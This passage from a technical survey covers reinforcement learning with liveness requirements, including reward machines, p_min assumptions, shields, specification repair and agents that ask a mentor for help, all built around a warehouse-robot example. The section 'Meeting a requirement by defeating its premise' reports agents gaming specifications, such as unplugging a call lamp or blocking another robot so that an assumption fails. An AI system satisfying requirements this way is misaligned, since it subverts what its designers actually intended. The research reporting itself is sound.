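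Their reward comes from a *reward machine*, an automaton that reads the run and outputs the reward. It records every transition that has occurred and treats them as the complete graph. In that graph, it selects a set of states, with one fixed action in each, where the robot would keep meeting the requirement. The reward is 1 per step while the robot stays in the set and takes those actions. If the robot deviates, the reward is 0 until a new transition occurs, and the machine then selects a set again. The selected set may not be closed, meaning that the fixed actions could lead out of it through a transition not yet recorded. But a robot that repeats the same actions forever will, with probability one, eventually trigger every transition they can cause, so it can't earn reward forever from such a set. The machine needs exponentially many states because it has to store which transitions have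 occurred.

Le and colleagues learn from this reward by solving a series of discounted problems. Stage k uses the discount factor 1 − 1/k, with an allowed error of 1/k and an allowed failure probability of 1/k². These failure probabilities have a finite sum, so only finitely many stages fail. From some stage on, every policy is exactly optimal. At the gate that opens one time in a hundred, the robot would hurry until about stage 900, when the discount factor passes 0.9989, and then start to wait.

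Palasamudram and colleagues guess p_min instead. In stage k, they assume that p_min is 1/2^k and use the same number as the permitted error and failure probability. Once 1/2^k is below both the true p_min and the gap between the best policy and the next best, their policies are exactly optimal, apart from finitely many failed stages. The 2024 proof also gives a stage after which every policy is optimal, although Palasamudram and colleagues describe that result as convergence of values only and present theirs as stronger. They add an account of what determines that stage. If every probability in the four-place warehouse is a multiple of 1/100, their bound puts it at stage 253 at the latest.

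They also implemented a modified version of their algorithm. The proof requires a number of runs in each stage that they call "astronomically large", so they used a much smaller number, which grows with k² and the number of states found so far. They tested this version ten times on each of nine standard verification problems, mostly network and coordination protocols. The table gives six of these problems.

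| Problem | States | Best probability | Learned policy | Stage reached | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJ 3 | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 55 |
| Dining philosophers | 956 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 35,487 |
| Rabin 3 | 27,766 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 453,868 |
| CSMA 2-2 | 1,038 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 2 | 569,282,328 |
| Pacman | 498 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 7 | 9,950,147 |
| Zeroconf | 670 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 | 11,732 |

The median was stage 2, and in Rabin 3 the learner saw only 3.9% of the states. These are good results, but most of the problems don't test the theory hard. In six of the nine, the best probability is 1, so the graph alone determines which policies are optimal. In Zeroconf it is 0, so every policy is optimal. The transition probabilities can matter only in CSMA and Pacman.

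In the dining philosophers problem, the policy was optimal from stage 2, but the lower and upper bounds on its value began to converge only around stage 16, so in between the owner would have had an optimal policy but no proof that it was even good.

### What an owner can conclude today

| Guarantee | What the owner must supply | What follows about the policies |
|---|---|---|
| ω-PAC, after it stops (Perez and colleagues) | T | The final policy is within 6ε of the best, with confidence 1 − δ |
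| A limit on mistakes (Svoboda and colleagues) | ℓ | With high confidence, at most N policies are ever bad, but today's may be one of them |
| Regret (Majumdar and colleagues) | p_min | With high confidence, the policies so far are close to the best on average, once K is large enough |
| Optimal in the limit (Le and colleagues, Palasamudram and colleagues) | Nothing | Nothing about today's policy |

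Only the first of these guarantees lets the owner stop the learning on a known day and be sure the policy then in use is good. An agent with a regret of √K over K episodes could still use a useless policy in every episode whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on), which is 1,000 of the first million. The owner can instead pick one of the past policies at random. If the average regret so far is at most 0.01, the expected loss from a random pick is also at most 0.01.

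### No data can confirm p_min

All of the guarantees in the table except those in the limit depend on p_min, and a learner cannot confirm from any amount of data that p_min is low enough, for the same reason that no learner can tell the twin buildings apart in time. It can detect a p_min that is too high. For example, if some transition occurs once in 100,000 tries, a p_min of 0.01 is almost certainly wrong.

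With p_min set to 0.01, the learner rules out a skid after 459 trips without one and estimates that its chance of a mistake is below 1%. The table shows the actual chance of a mistake.

| True chance of a skid per hurried trip | Chance that 459 trips show none | Average number of hurried trips before a fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95.5% | 10,000 |
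| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 100,000 |

If the learner misses the skid, hurrying looks as safe as walking, and the desk, the corridor and the inspection point form an end component in the learned graph with hurrying included. The reduction to reachability then puts all three places in X whether the robot walks or hurries. A policy that always hurries appears to meet the inspection requirement with probability one, but the robot will fall with probability one. The policy's true value is therefore 0, and the actual error is 1 where the learner might have stated 0.05.

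In the 2018 result of Křetínský and colleagues, the owner supplied the graph separately, so setting p_min too high could reduce only the robot's reward. Here the learner uses p_min to build the graph, so the same mistake can make it violate the requirement.

Guessing lower and lower values avoids a permanent mistake, but the owner can't tell when the guess is low enough. For a skid that happens once in 10,000 trips, Palasamudram's guesses fall below the true probability at stage 14. At stage 13, the owner can't use the data to distinguish this building from one where the guess was already low enough at stage 7.

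The ECD avoids the problem for reachability requirements, because setting it too low only narrows the learner's guarantee. For "keep coming back to inspect", the owner must first reduce the requirement to reachability, which requires knowing the graph. The construction by Hahn and colleagues, in which each inspection may end the run, doesn't require the graph, but the right ζ depends on unknown probabilities.

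A cautious owner can choose a very low p_min, but the robot then needs more data. At 0.0001, it needs 46,050 hurried trips before it can rule out a skid with the same confidence. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, it will fall about five times during those trips. In a simulator those falls do no damage, but there the owner could also read p_min from the program.

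## Earning reward while meeting a liveness requirement, from 2022

Most learners that rely on p_min only have to meet a requirement. The warehouse owner also wants parcels packed, so the learner should find a policy that earns well among those that keep the robot inspecting. Křetínský and colleagues proved in 2018 that a learner can do this for mean payoff, but left efficient implementation open. From 2022 on, several groups built algorithms that people can run.

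### The cheapest of the most reliable policies

*Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2022) gives the agent costs instead of rewards. The learner considers only the policies most likely to meet the requirement, and among those it minimises J + λg. J is the expected total cost until the run settles into its long-run behaviour, g is the average cost per step from then on, and the owner chooses the weight λ. Both J and g count only runs that meet the requirement.

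An example about sending a packet shows why the requirement is kept separate from the cost. On one route, a hacker reads every packet and passes it on. On the other, a hacker steals the packet with probability p and otherwise leaves it alone. Only the second route can be safe. If a designer tried to express this through average cost alone, with a cost of R for a delivered packet and S for a stolen one, the first route would cost R and the second pS + (1 − p)R. The second is lower only if R is greater than S, so the designer would have to give delivery a higher cost than theft.

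The algorithm needs p_min and a simulator in which it can try any action in any state. It also needs every cost to be positive, since otherwise the robot could circle forever at no cost instead of heading for its goal. It works in four steps:

1. Try every action in every state, a number of times proportional to 1/p_min, to learn the transition graph. Then find the end components in which the robot can keep meeting the requirement.
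2. In each of these components, find the policy with the lowest average cost, ignoring the requirement. Then make it choose a random permitted action with a small probability η.
3. Find the cheapest route to these components, with a large cost for never arriving.
4. Follow the route, then the policy for the component it leads to.

As in the 2018 strategy, the random actions take the robot to every state of the component again and again. In one of the paper's examples, the lowest-cost loop has a cost of 4 per step but misses the required state. A robot that chooses every action at random visits that state, at a cost of 5 per step. A robot that follows that loop but occasionally acts at random also visits the state, and its cost per step is barely more than 4.

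With high probability, the resulting policy is within ε_φ of the highest possible probability of success and within ε_V of the lowest cost. For the route in step 3, the number of tries of each action in each state grows as

|S|²V⁴ / (c²ε_V²ε_φ⁴),

where V is an upper bound on the total cost and c is the lowest cost of any step. Halving the permitted error in the success probability therefore takes 16 times as much data. In a test with Pac-Man, the theory called for about 350 tries of each action just to learn the graph, but the algorithm found a good policy after 11. The guarantee doesn't apply after 11 tries, and the test runs lasted at most 100 steps.

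Voloshin and colleagues acknowledge that their policy may take exponentially long to complete a single round of a repeated task. Suppose the inspection point is five steps from the desk, and the lowest-cost policy always heads back to the desk. If random actions give the robot a 1% chance of moving toward the inspection point at each step, it needs about 10 billion steps on average to get there. It still inspects infinitely often with probability one. Voloshin and colleagues suggest writing a time limit into the requirement or adding a cost for slow progress. The added cost can't make the robot less likely to meet the requirement, because the method uses cost only to choose among policies that already meet it as reliably as possible.

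### Discounted reward

Zeitler, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints*, point out that a policy within ε_φ of the best may still sometimes fail to meet the requirement, even if another policy never would. They therefore maximise discounted reward only among policies that meet the requirement with probability one.

Under a safety requirement, a best policy exists and needs neither memory nor randomness. There may be no best policy under a reachability or recurrence requirement, as with the robot that loses less the longer it delays its one inspection. In the paper's example, an agent earns 1 on every second step until it goes to its goal, where it must stay and earns nothing. With γ = 0.99, its total can get arbitrarily close to 49.7, but the only policy without memory or randomness that reaches the goal earns 0.

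An algorithm can still come within any chosen ε of the limit in polynomial time, if it knows the MDP:

1. Remove every state from which no policy meets the requirement with probability one, and every action that could lead to such a state.
2. In what remains, compute the policy with the highest discounted reward, ignoring the requirement.
3. Compute a second policy that meets the requirement with probability one from every remaining state.
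4. Follow the first policy for k steps and the second one forever after.

With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, k = 688 is enough, since the discounted rewards after 688 steps add up to less than 0.1. The proof has the inequality for k reversed. An automaton extends the method from recurrence to every omega-regular requirement.

At one step per second, the warehouse robot would pack parcels for 11 and a half minutes, then shuttle between the corridor and the inspection point forever without packing another. This is near-optimal because the robot would already have earned 99.9 of a possible 100. Mean payoff has the opposite defect, because it allows a robot to be optimal while its inspections die out.

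Zeitler and colleagues also prove that a randomised policy without memory can earn the same discounted reward as the original policy. In each state, it takes each action in proportion to how often the original policy took it there, with later visits discounted. The warehouse robot would then leave its desk with a probability of about 1 in 100,000 at each step. Its first inspection would come after 28 hours on average instead of 11 and a half minutes, although both policies have the same value. An owner who cares about this delay has to account for it in the requirement or the reward.

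For an agent that doesn't know the MDP, the method translates the problem into an ordinary reward. A counter tracks the number of steps. After a certain step, each visit to the required state has a small probability of ending a test successfully. If the test has not ended by step m, the agent receives a large penalty. The proof covers only policies that treat all steps after the first k alike, so an agent can't keep visiting the required state until the test ends and then stop.

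They call the assumptions of Voloshin and colleagues very strong, but their own method still effectively needs something like p_min. Their proof uses the smallest probability of any possible path of a given length to separate good policies from bad ones, and a designer would need to know something about that number to be sure that m and the penalty are large enough.

### Aircraft and satellites

In the experiments, a simulated aircraft follows a leader. At each step, the agent chooses between an experimental controller, which earns a reward of 1, and a safe controller, which earns nothing. In the first task, the aircraft must reach a region near the leader without getting too close to it. The second task adds two obstacles. In the third, two aircraft must keep returning to the region without getting too close to each other or the leader. Each table entry gives the share of the maximum reward,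 followed by the share of episodes that met the requirement.

| Method | One aircraft | With obstacles | Two aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, penalty for unsafe behaviour only | 78%, 2% | 94%, 20% | 99%, 0% |
| PPO, penalty for missing the region as well | 53%, 100% | 89%, 100% | 59%, 100% |
| Soft actor-critic (SAC), same penalties | 49%, 100% | 93%, 100% | 100%, 0% |
| CPO | 41%, 100% | 24%, 0% | 23%, 12% |

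These are the best policies from each method's training. Only PPO with both penalties succeeded at all three tasks. On the third task, SAC used the experimental controller at every step and never sent either aircraft towards the region, so it earned full reward but never succeeded.

The penalty was large enough to make SAC's policy worse than any successful one. After discounting, it equals the most that an agent could earn on an endless run, so SAC's policy scored slightly below zero, whereas any successful policy scores at least zero. The learning algorithm missed the better policies, and Zeitler and colleagues suspect that it explored too little. In an environment with more randomness, the penalty could be too small. A policy that fails 1% of the time loses only 1% of the maximum reward, so accepting that risk might still earn an agent more overall.

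In another task, a satellite had to move to a new orbit using as little thrust as possible. The best policy used 57% more energy than the theoretical minimum. With a second satellite in the way, the best policy used 37% more. An obstacle can't reduce the energy the journey requires, so the difference probably comes from the large variation between training runs.

All these experiments replace the infinite requirement with a limit of T steps per episode. In the task with two aircraft, once both have visited the region, the episode either ends in success, with some probability, or continues and both must visit again. The agents could also see how much time had passed, so they could treat later steps differently, whereas the proof requires them to treat all later steps alike. The 100% success rates therefore concern a finite version of the requirement and are not direct evidence that a policy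 would keep returning forever.

### Average reward without resets

Kazemi and colleagues' agent learns in one continuing run, without episodes, and does not estimate transition probabilities. The requirement must be *absolutely live*, meaning that an acceptable run stays acceptable when any finite beginning is added to it. "Inspect at some time" and "keep coming back to inspect" both qualify, so mistakes during training can't violate them. "Never enter the stairwell" does not qualify. They also assume a communicating MDP, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, so their robot must work in a building without the stairwell.

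The reward has two modes. In the first, the robot earns its ordinary reward, and at each step there is a small probability β of switching to the second. The second mode subtracts a fixed amount from the reward, which makes every step worse than any step in the first mode. It lasts until the robot makes progress on its requirement, for example by inspecting. With β = 0.001, the warehouse robot would work for about 1,000 steps between inspections and earn about 0.996 per step.

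For every ε above zero, a small enough β gives a finite-memory policy that meets the requirement with the highest possible probability and earns within ε of the best average reward. To reach the exact optimum, the owner has to lower β towards zero as the robot runs, which makes the inspections less and less frequent.

To check a requirement such as "eventually stay at the desk for good, or eventually stay away from it for good", the automaton must choose one of the two options and can't switch afterwards. The building and the automaton together are then no longer communicating, although the building alone is. Kazemi and colleagues add an action that restarts the automaton but incurs a penalty. The agent can restart finitely many times and still meet an absolute liveness requirement, because a finite beginning doesn't affect whether such a requirement is met. The penalty must be large enough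 that the agent gains nothing by restarting forever.

In seven small tasks with up to 28 environment states, the learned policies met the requirement with probability one. Their average reward was within 0.004 of the best in six tasks and 0.1 below it in the seventh. However, the thresholds for β and the restart penalty depend on the unknown environment, and the researchers tuned all settings by hand.

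They also compared their method with the earlier reward translations by Hahn and Bozkurt on tasks without a separate reward. They tried 200 random combinations of settings for each method and task, with 10 million steps of training and no resets. On many tasks, no combination worked for the older methods. At least one combination worked for the new method on every task, but an owner with a single robot and no way to check the policy wouldn't know which to use.

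### Steering a trained policy

The strategy templates of Anand and colleagues can add a liveness requirement to a policy that is already trained. Besides the counter that makes a robot increasingly likely to leave its desk, their shield keeps a counter for each action that must eventually stop. Each use of such an action lowers its weight by the enforcement setting γ (not a discount factor here). With γ = 0.01, a robot that would choose the front desk 90% of the time can use it 90 times before its weight reaches zero.

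The owner has to supply the transition graph but no probabilities or rewards. If the graph is correct, every shielded run that starts where success is possible follows the template, so the robot meets the requirement surely or almost surely, depending on the template. In a good end component, a small enough γ sacrifices almost no average reward. For requirements that can be met surely, a suitable γ also guarantees any frequency of visits up to one per |Q| steps, where |Q| is the number of states. These are separate theorems, and the first needs a small γ while more frequent visits need a larger one, so an owner can't count on high reward and frequent visits from the same setting.

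On 383 random grids, a higher γ gave more visits and less reward, especially when the required place was far from the rewarding one. Making the trained policy slightly more random everywhere also guarantees infinitely many visits in a good end component, but the visits were always very infrequent. The counters produced many more visits for a similar reward.

The owner can also change γ while the robot is working, for instance by raising it after an alarm. Anand and colleagues note that this makes discounted reward easy to handle, because the owner can keep γ low at first and raise it later. This closely resembles Zeitler's switch after k steps.

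Computing a shield for a cooking game with 2.2 million states took about an hour. For a simulated lunar lander, the researchers had no graph. The lander's state has eight continuous dimensions, but they used only its position, which they divided into a 60 × 60 grid. They assumed that each control action moves the lander by exactly one cell, which is far from true. The trained policy could land safely but did not aim for the landing pad, which was placed at random. In 200 trials, it landed on the pad 10.5% of the time. A safety shield against leaving the area or landing off the pad raised this to 31%, and the liveness shield, with a well-chosen γ, raised it to 87%. The liveness shield also got the lander to the pad in fewer steps.

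The lander still failed in 26 of the 200 trials. The theorem does not apply to these trials because the graph was only a rough guess, so the shield provided useful guidance but no guarantee.

### Repairing false assumptions

Many requirements are reasonable only if the environment behaves in certain ways. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, use a format called GR(1), in which a designer writes "if these assumptions hold, the agent will do the following". The assumptions and the agent's obligations can each include both rules about single steps and events that must happen infinitely often.

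One example is a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water gets high, but must be off after a methane reading, because running it could cause an explosion. The designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules conflict and the original shield has no permissible action.

When their program detects a violation of the assumptions, it weakens them until they fit what happened and checks whether the agent can still keep all its promises. If not, it weakens the promises too, and then builds a new shield. In the mine, the first rule becomes "run the pump after high water *if there is no methane*". The program records each change in human-readable form.

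The researchers trained agents in a mine where the assumption held and tested them in one where it did not. They scored success by the repaired rules:

| Controller | Reward in the test | Success in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Learning agent without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learning agent with the original shield, switched off when the rules conflict | −747 | 0% |
| Learning agent with the adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |
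| Fixed controller built from the repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% |

The adaptive shield lost little reward compared with the original shield, and the agent did much better than a fixed controller that followed the same rules.

They also considered the liveness requirement that high water must always go down eventually. No controller can guarantee this if methane might stay forever, so they added the assumption that the mine is free of methane for two steps in a row infinitely often. No finite observation can show that this assumption is false, so after a long wait the program can only issue a warning.

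The shield only keeps the liveness requirement achievable, although the title describes it as preserving liveness. A shield of this kind would therefore let the warehouse robot pack forever.

The second test used Seaquest, where the submarine must never run out of oxygen and should keep reaching divers at several depths. The designer assumed that oxygen falls by one unit per step, but in the test it fell by two once it reached 48. Agents with shields based on the assumed rate ran out of oxygen in almost every episode. The agent with the adaptive shield never did, and scored 58.8, compared with 20.0 and 22.5 for two methods that use penalties or budgets instead of a shield.

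The repair made the rules achievable again by deleting two of the rescue goals. The 100% success rate counts only the oxygen rule, because the researchers say a shield can't enforce the rescue goals. Georgescu and colleagues prove that a repair never makes the guarantees stricter. In principle it could weaken them until nothing is left, but only if every stricter repair fails. So someone has to read the record of changes to find out what the agent is still guaranteed to do.

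### Meeting a requirement by defeating its premise

An agent can also make an assumption false on purpose. Suppose the robot must inspect infinitely often if a call lamp lights infinitely often. If the robot unplugs the lamp, the lamp lights only finitely often, so the robot meets its requirement without inspecting again. If it would otherwise have to answer each call promptly, it also earns more reward this way, because unplugging the lamp takes a few steps once and saves four steps of packing for each inspection avoided.

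Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, found that standard software produces such strategies. In their example, two robots share a maze with two rows of three cells, and walls at both ends mean they can change rows only in the middle. The first robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners, on the assumption that the second keeps visiting the other two. They could take turns in the middle, but in the strategy the software produced, the first robot waits until the second has gone up, then moves into the lower left corner and stays there forever. The second robot can then no longer reach one of its corners, so the assumption is false and the first robot no longer has to visit its own.

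The standard algorithm returned a blocking strategy in all five tested sizes of this maze. Blocking is also simpler than cooperating. In the maze with 20 rows, the blocking strategy had 64 states, while a strategy that visited the corners had 5,799.

Majumdar and colleagues also require a strategy to be *non-conflicting*, which means that after every finite history it allows, the environment must still have some way to fulfil its liveness assumptions. The robot that unplugs the lamp breaks this condition because the lamp can't light again.

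A requirement in the usual sense is a set of runs, so it can't express this condition, which depends on what else could have happened. If the lamp stays dark during a run, the robot may have unplugged it, or nobody may have called. The designer therefore can't add the condition to the formula as another clause and needs a different algorithm. The paper's algorithm has the same worst-case growth as the standard one, quadratic in the number of states, but it was about ten times slower in the tests. For example, it took 201 seconds instead of 21 for the maze with 20 rows. When the second robot could jump over the first, which made blocking impossible, the standard algorithm also found strategies that visited the corners.

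The condition requires only that the environment have some way to succeed, which the environment may not be able to use. Suppose the second robot has to return to the lower left corner to recharge before it can go to the upper right. The first robot's strategy may leave the upper right corner open but block the way back to the lower left. The condition is still met, even though the second robot's battery runs out. In other environments, no non-conflicting strategy exists.

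The method also assumes a known game without rewards or probabilities. The algorithms of Voloshin, Zeitler, Kazemi and Anand all accept any policy whose runs meet the formula, so none of them rules out unplugging the lamp. The adaptive shield doesn't rule it out either, because standard GR(1) synthesis counts a state as safe even if the agent can succeed from there only by blocking an assumption. This does no harm in the mine, since the pump does not affect methane. The warehouse owner could add a safety rule against touching the plug, and a shield can enforce that rule, but the robot might then park in front of the call button instead.

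## Irreversible mistakes while learning, from 2024

The robots that learned without falling all relied on something their owner provided, such as a transition graph for building a shield or a policy with a known safety margin. The others fell during training, and somebody carried them back up. Now suppose the owner has no map, nobody can carry the robot, and it has only one run in which to learn.

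### Two doors

The robot stands in a hall with two identical doors. One leads to a packing desk, where it would earn 1 per step forever, and the other to the stairwell, where it would earn nothing forever. It can also earn 0.3 per step by waiting in the hall. In a second building, the doors are swapped.

Until the robot opens a door, both buildings produce the same data. If x is the probability that it ever opens one, then in at least one building it falls with probability x/2 or more. With probability 1 − x it waits forever and loses 0.7 per step. So a robot that always picks a door falls at least half the time in one of the buildings, and a robot that never falls in either gives up 70% of the reward. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses a similar pair of environments to show that no learner can avoid a loss that grows in proportion to time. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and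 colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

The twin buildings example from 2021 was hard because the decisive event could be arbitrarily rare, and p_min solved that problem. Here p_min is 1 and doesn't help, because the first informative sample may be fatal. The robot needs a way to learn about the doors without opening them.

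Most regret bounds avoid the problem by assumption. Many require a communicating MDP, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. If the robot could climb out of the stairwell in 50 steps, it would lose about 51 steps of packing just once after choosing the wrong door, and its average loss would tend to zero. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) is a recent study of this case. Other bounds assume that the agent returns to its starting state after each episode. Still others compare the agent only with what it could achieve from its current state. By that measure, a robot at the bottom of the stairs incurs no further regret, because every action there is equally useless.

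### Trying everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that meeting even this last, lenient standard can be fatal to an agent. The paper calls an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment with computable probabilities, its expected discounted reward approaches the best it could still achieve from its current situation.

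Suppose such an agent has leaned on the stairwell railing nine times and never does so again. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the real one until the agent leans a tenth time, and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent cannot rule this out from its data, and in that environment it would be far from optimal. So it must lean a tenth time, and by the same argument an eleventh, and so on forever. If each attempt carries the same small risk of a fall, the agent will eventually fall with probability one.

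The theorem is that, with probability one, every event either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a lot of ability before it could no longer harm itself. They assume that the agent's reward does not stay near the maximum forever, since the agent could then stop exploring.

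The first half of the proof is in effect a fairness guarantee, like the one for Křetínský's 2018 learner. That learner had pruned every fatal action beforehand. Without pruning, the same guarantee means that the agent will break any safety requirement it keeps getting a chance to break.

The theorem applies to existing designs such as Inq, an agent from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) that explores more when it expects to learn more. But there is little reason to want an agent to be optimal in every computable environment. A warehouse owner, for example, can accept a robot that would do badly in a world where leaning on the railing for the tenth time brings an enormous reward.

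An agent that weighs hypotheses by their probability can stop exploring. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always earns 0.5, while another earns 0 at first and may switch to earning 1 forever at some unknown step. After an unsuccessful try at step 100, the agent gives a probability of 102/103 to the hypothesis that the switch never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, another try is worth at most 0.455, so the agent settles for 0.5. It isn't asymptotically optimal, because it may miss the reward of 1 if the switch does come.

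### Learning from nearby places

If danger builds up gradually, a robot can recognise it from a distance. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, assume that a measurable safety feature, such as the slope of the ground, changes by at most L per metre. Suppose a robot can manage slopes of up to 25 degrees, slopes change by at most 2 degrees per metre, and the robot has measured 15 degrees, give or take 1, at one spot. Everywhere within 4.5 metres of that spot is then safe, because the slope there is at most 16 + 2 × 4.5 = 25 degrees.

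Their algorithm, SafeMDP, starts in a region the designer knows to be safe. It sends the robot to a new spot only if the spot is safe by this kind of calculation and the robot has safe routes there and back. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robot never enters an unsafe state. After a bounded number of measurements, it has also explored everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy.

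In a simulation with real terrain data from Mars, a rover explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations and avoided a crater it could not have left. A version that ignored the route back soon got stuck. The researchers used less cautious settings than the theorem requires, aiming for safety at each iteration instead of over the whole run, so the proof doesn't cover this result.

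SafeMDP assumes that the outcome of every action is known and deterministic, so it has to learn only which places are dangerous. These assumptions don't help with the two doors, because the floor is level right up to the first stair. With a correct L, SafeMDP would stay in the hall, but if L were too low, it could calculate that the stairwell is safe and walk in.

### An adviser who knows the traps

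Someone who knows the environment could help a learning agent avoid irreversible mistakes. Kosoy's agent can let an adviser take any step for it, and it observes what the adviser does. An action enters a trap if it lowers the best reward achievable in the long run. The adviser must never enter a trap, and in every state it must have more than some fixed probability ε of taking a best action. Within these limits the adviser may act at random, so the agent can't succeed just by handing over every step.

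The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the building and the adviser's habits. It picks one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis it hasn't discarded. If so, the action is safe whichever of them is true. If not, the agent delegates. In the hall, its two hypotheses differ about the doors, so it delegates. The adviser goes through the left door, and the agent discards the hypothesis that ruled this out.

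As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the regret per step shrinks like (1 − γ)^(1/4) and the number of delegations grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4). With γ = 0.9999, a horizon of about 10,000 steps, these powers equal 0.1 and 10, but the factors multiplying them are large. With ten hypotheses, four actions and ε = 0.1, the regret bound is uninformative until the horizon exceeds about 32 million steps, even ignoring an unspecified constant.

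Cohen and colleagues also designed Mentee, an agent that has a mentor and works in all computable environments. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching its mentor, the more likely it is to let the mentor act. It starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of deferring tends to zero. In the limit, it earns at least as much as the mentor would from the same situation. A robot in the stairwell also satisfies that condition, since the mentor could do no better from there. Cohen and colleagues say that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that the agent may still destroy itself while acting on a wrong prediction.

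In a 10 × 10 grid with traps, Mentee had a mentor that avoided the traps and otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more reward than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and it deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

Kosoy's agent and Mentee both need the true environment to be among their hypotheses, and no real computer could update beliefs about every computable environment. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses the distance between situations instead.

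At each of T steps, the agent observes an input, such as a camera image, and either acts or asks a mentor and does what the mentor would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which here means any irreparable harm. The agent never observes these probabilities. Its score is the product of the probabilities for the actions taken, which is the probability of surviving all T steps, and its regret is the mentor's score minus its own. As T grows, both the *total* regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor should tend to zero. A small average regret per step would not be enough, because one fatal step in a million hardly changes the average.

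The main assumption is *local generalization*. Let m(x) be the mentor's action for input x, and μ(x, a) the probability that action a avoids catastrophe there. Then for any two inputs,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · distance(x, x′).

In other words, if the mentor did something in a similar situation, doing it here is almost as safe as asking.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of questions tends to zero, the worst-case regret tends to 1, so the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that its mentor would certainly have avoided. Suppose inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the agent may ask 1,000 questions in a million steps. The range is divided into 10,000 equal stretches. In each stretch, one of two actions carries no risk, and the other has a risk of catastrophe that rises from zero at the edges to 1 in 20,000 in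 the middle. Asking in one stretch teaches the agent nothing about the others, so it has to guess in at least 9,000 of them. It takes the wrong action about 450,000 times, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000, and has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

The mentor in this example follows 10,000 unrelated rules. The positive result requires the agent to know a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every combination of yes and no answers. Rules of the form "hurry if the floor is at least this dry" have a VC dimension of 1, because no cut-off makes the robot hurry on the wetter of two floors but not on the drier. A finite VC dimension is enough if each input comes from a distribution that isn't too concentrated. If an adversary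 can choose the exact inputs, the class must meet a stricter condition.

The algorithm then has three parts:

1. Keep a weight for each policy the mentor might be following, pick a policy at random by weight, and see what action it proposes.
2. Find the most similar earlier input that was unfamiliar enough to prompt a question and for which the mentor chose that same action. If even this one is further away than a threshold, ask the mentor and remember the answer.
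3. Otherwise, take the proposed action. At random steps, also ask the mentor, and lower the weight of every policy that would have answered differently.

The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes. Each mistake adds at most L times the threshold in risk, because the mentor has taken the same action in a similar situation. For n-dimensional inputs, the total regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)), up to logarithmic factors, while the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

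### From survival to reward

An agent can survive without doing its task well, and the 2024 paper left open whether a similar agent could also earn a high reward in an MDP with traps and no resets. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues proved in 2025 that it can, even if there are infinitely many states and the agent has no prior knowledge of the environment and never observes its rewards.

Their proof splits the agent's loss into two parts, one from acting worse than the mentor would in the same state and one from reaching worse states than the mentor would have reached. To bound the second part, they in effect treat drifting away from the mentor's likely states as a catastrophe. If the total regret for catastrophes is R, the agent loses at most (T + 1)·R in reward.

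The new agent's regret in reward and its number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The share of steps with a question, the average reward lost per step and the total added risk of catastrophe therefore all shrink as T^(−1/(2n+2)), apart from constants and logarithms:

| Dimensions | Value after a million steps | Steps until it falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10^8 |
| 2 | 10% | 10^12 |
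| 5 | 32% | 10^24 |
| 10 | 53% | 10^44 |

A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so a real robot with a camera could ask a question at nearly every step and still satisfy the theorem. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear when n is large and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They expect initial data to help considerably, because without it the agent has to cover the whole space of situations with questions.

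The risk tends to zero only because the agent knows the horizon T and is more cautious from the start when T is larger. According to the paper, the agent doesn't need to know T if it uses the standard trick of restarting with a horizon twice as long each time. But the risks of successive blocks add up. In one dimension, the total risk over an endless run is about six times the risk of the first block, or about 6% if the first block is 10^8 steps. The owner can make the total risk small by choosing a long first block, but can't eliminate it.

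### Whether the mentor is safe

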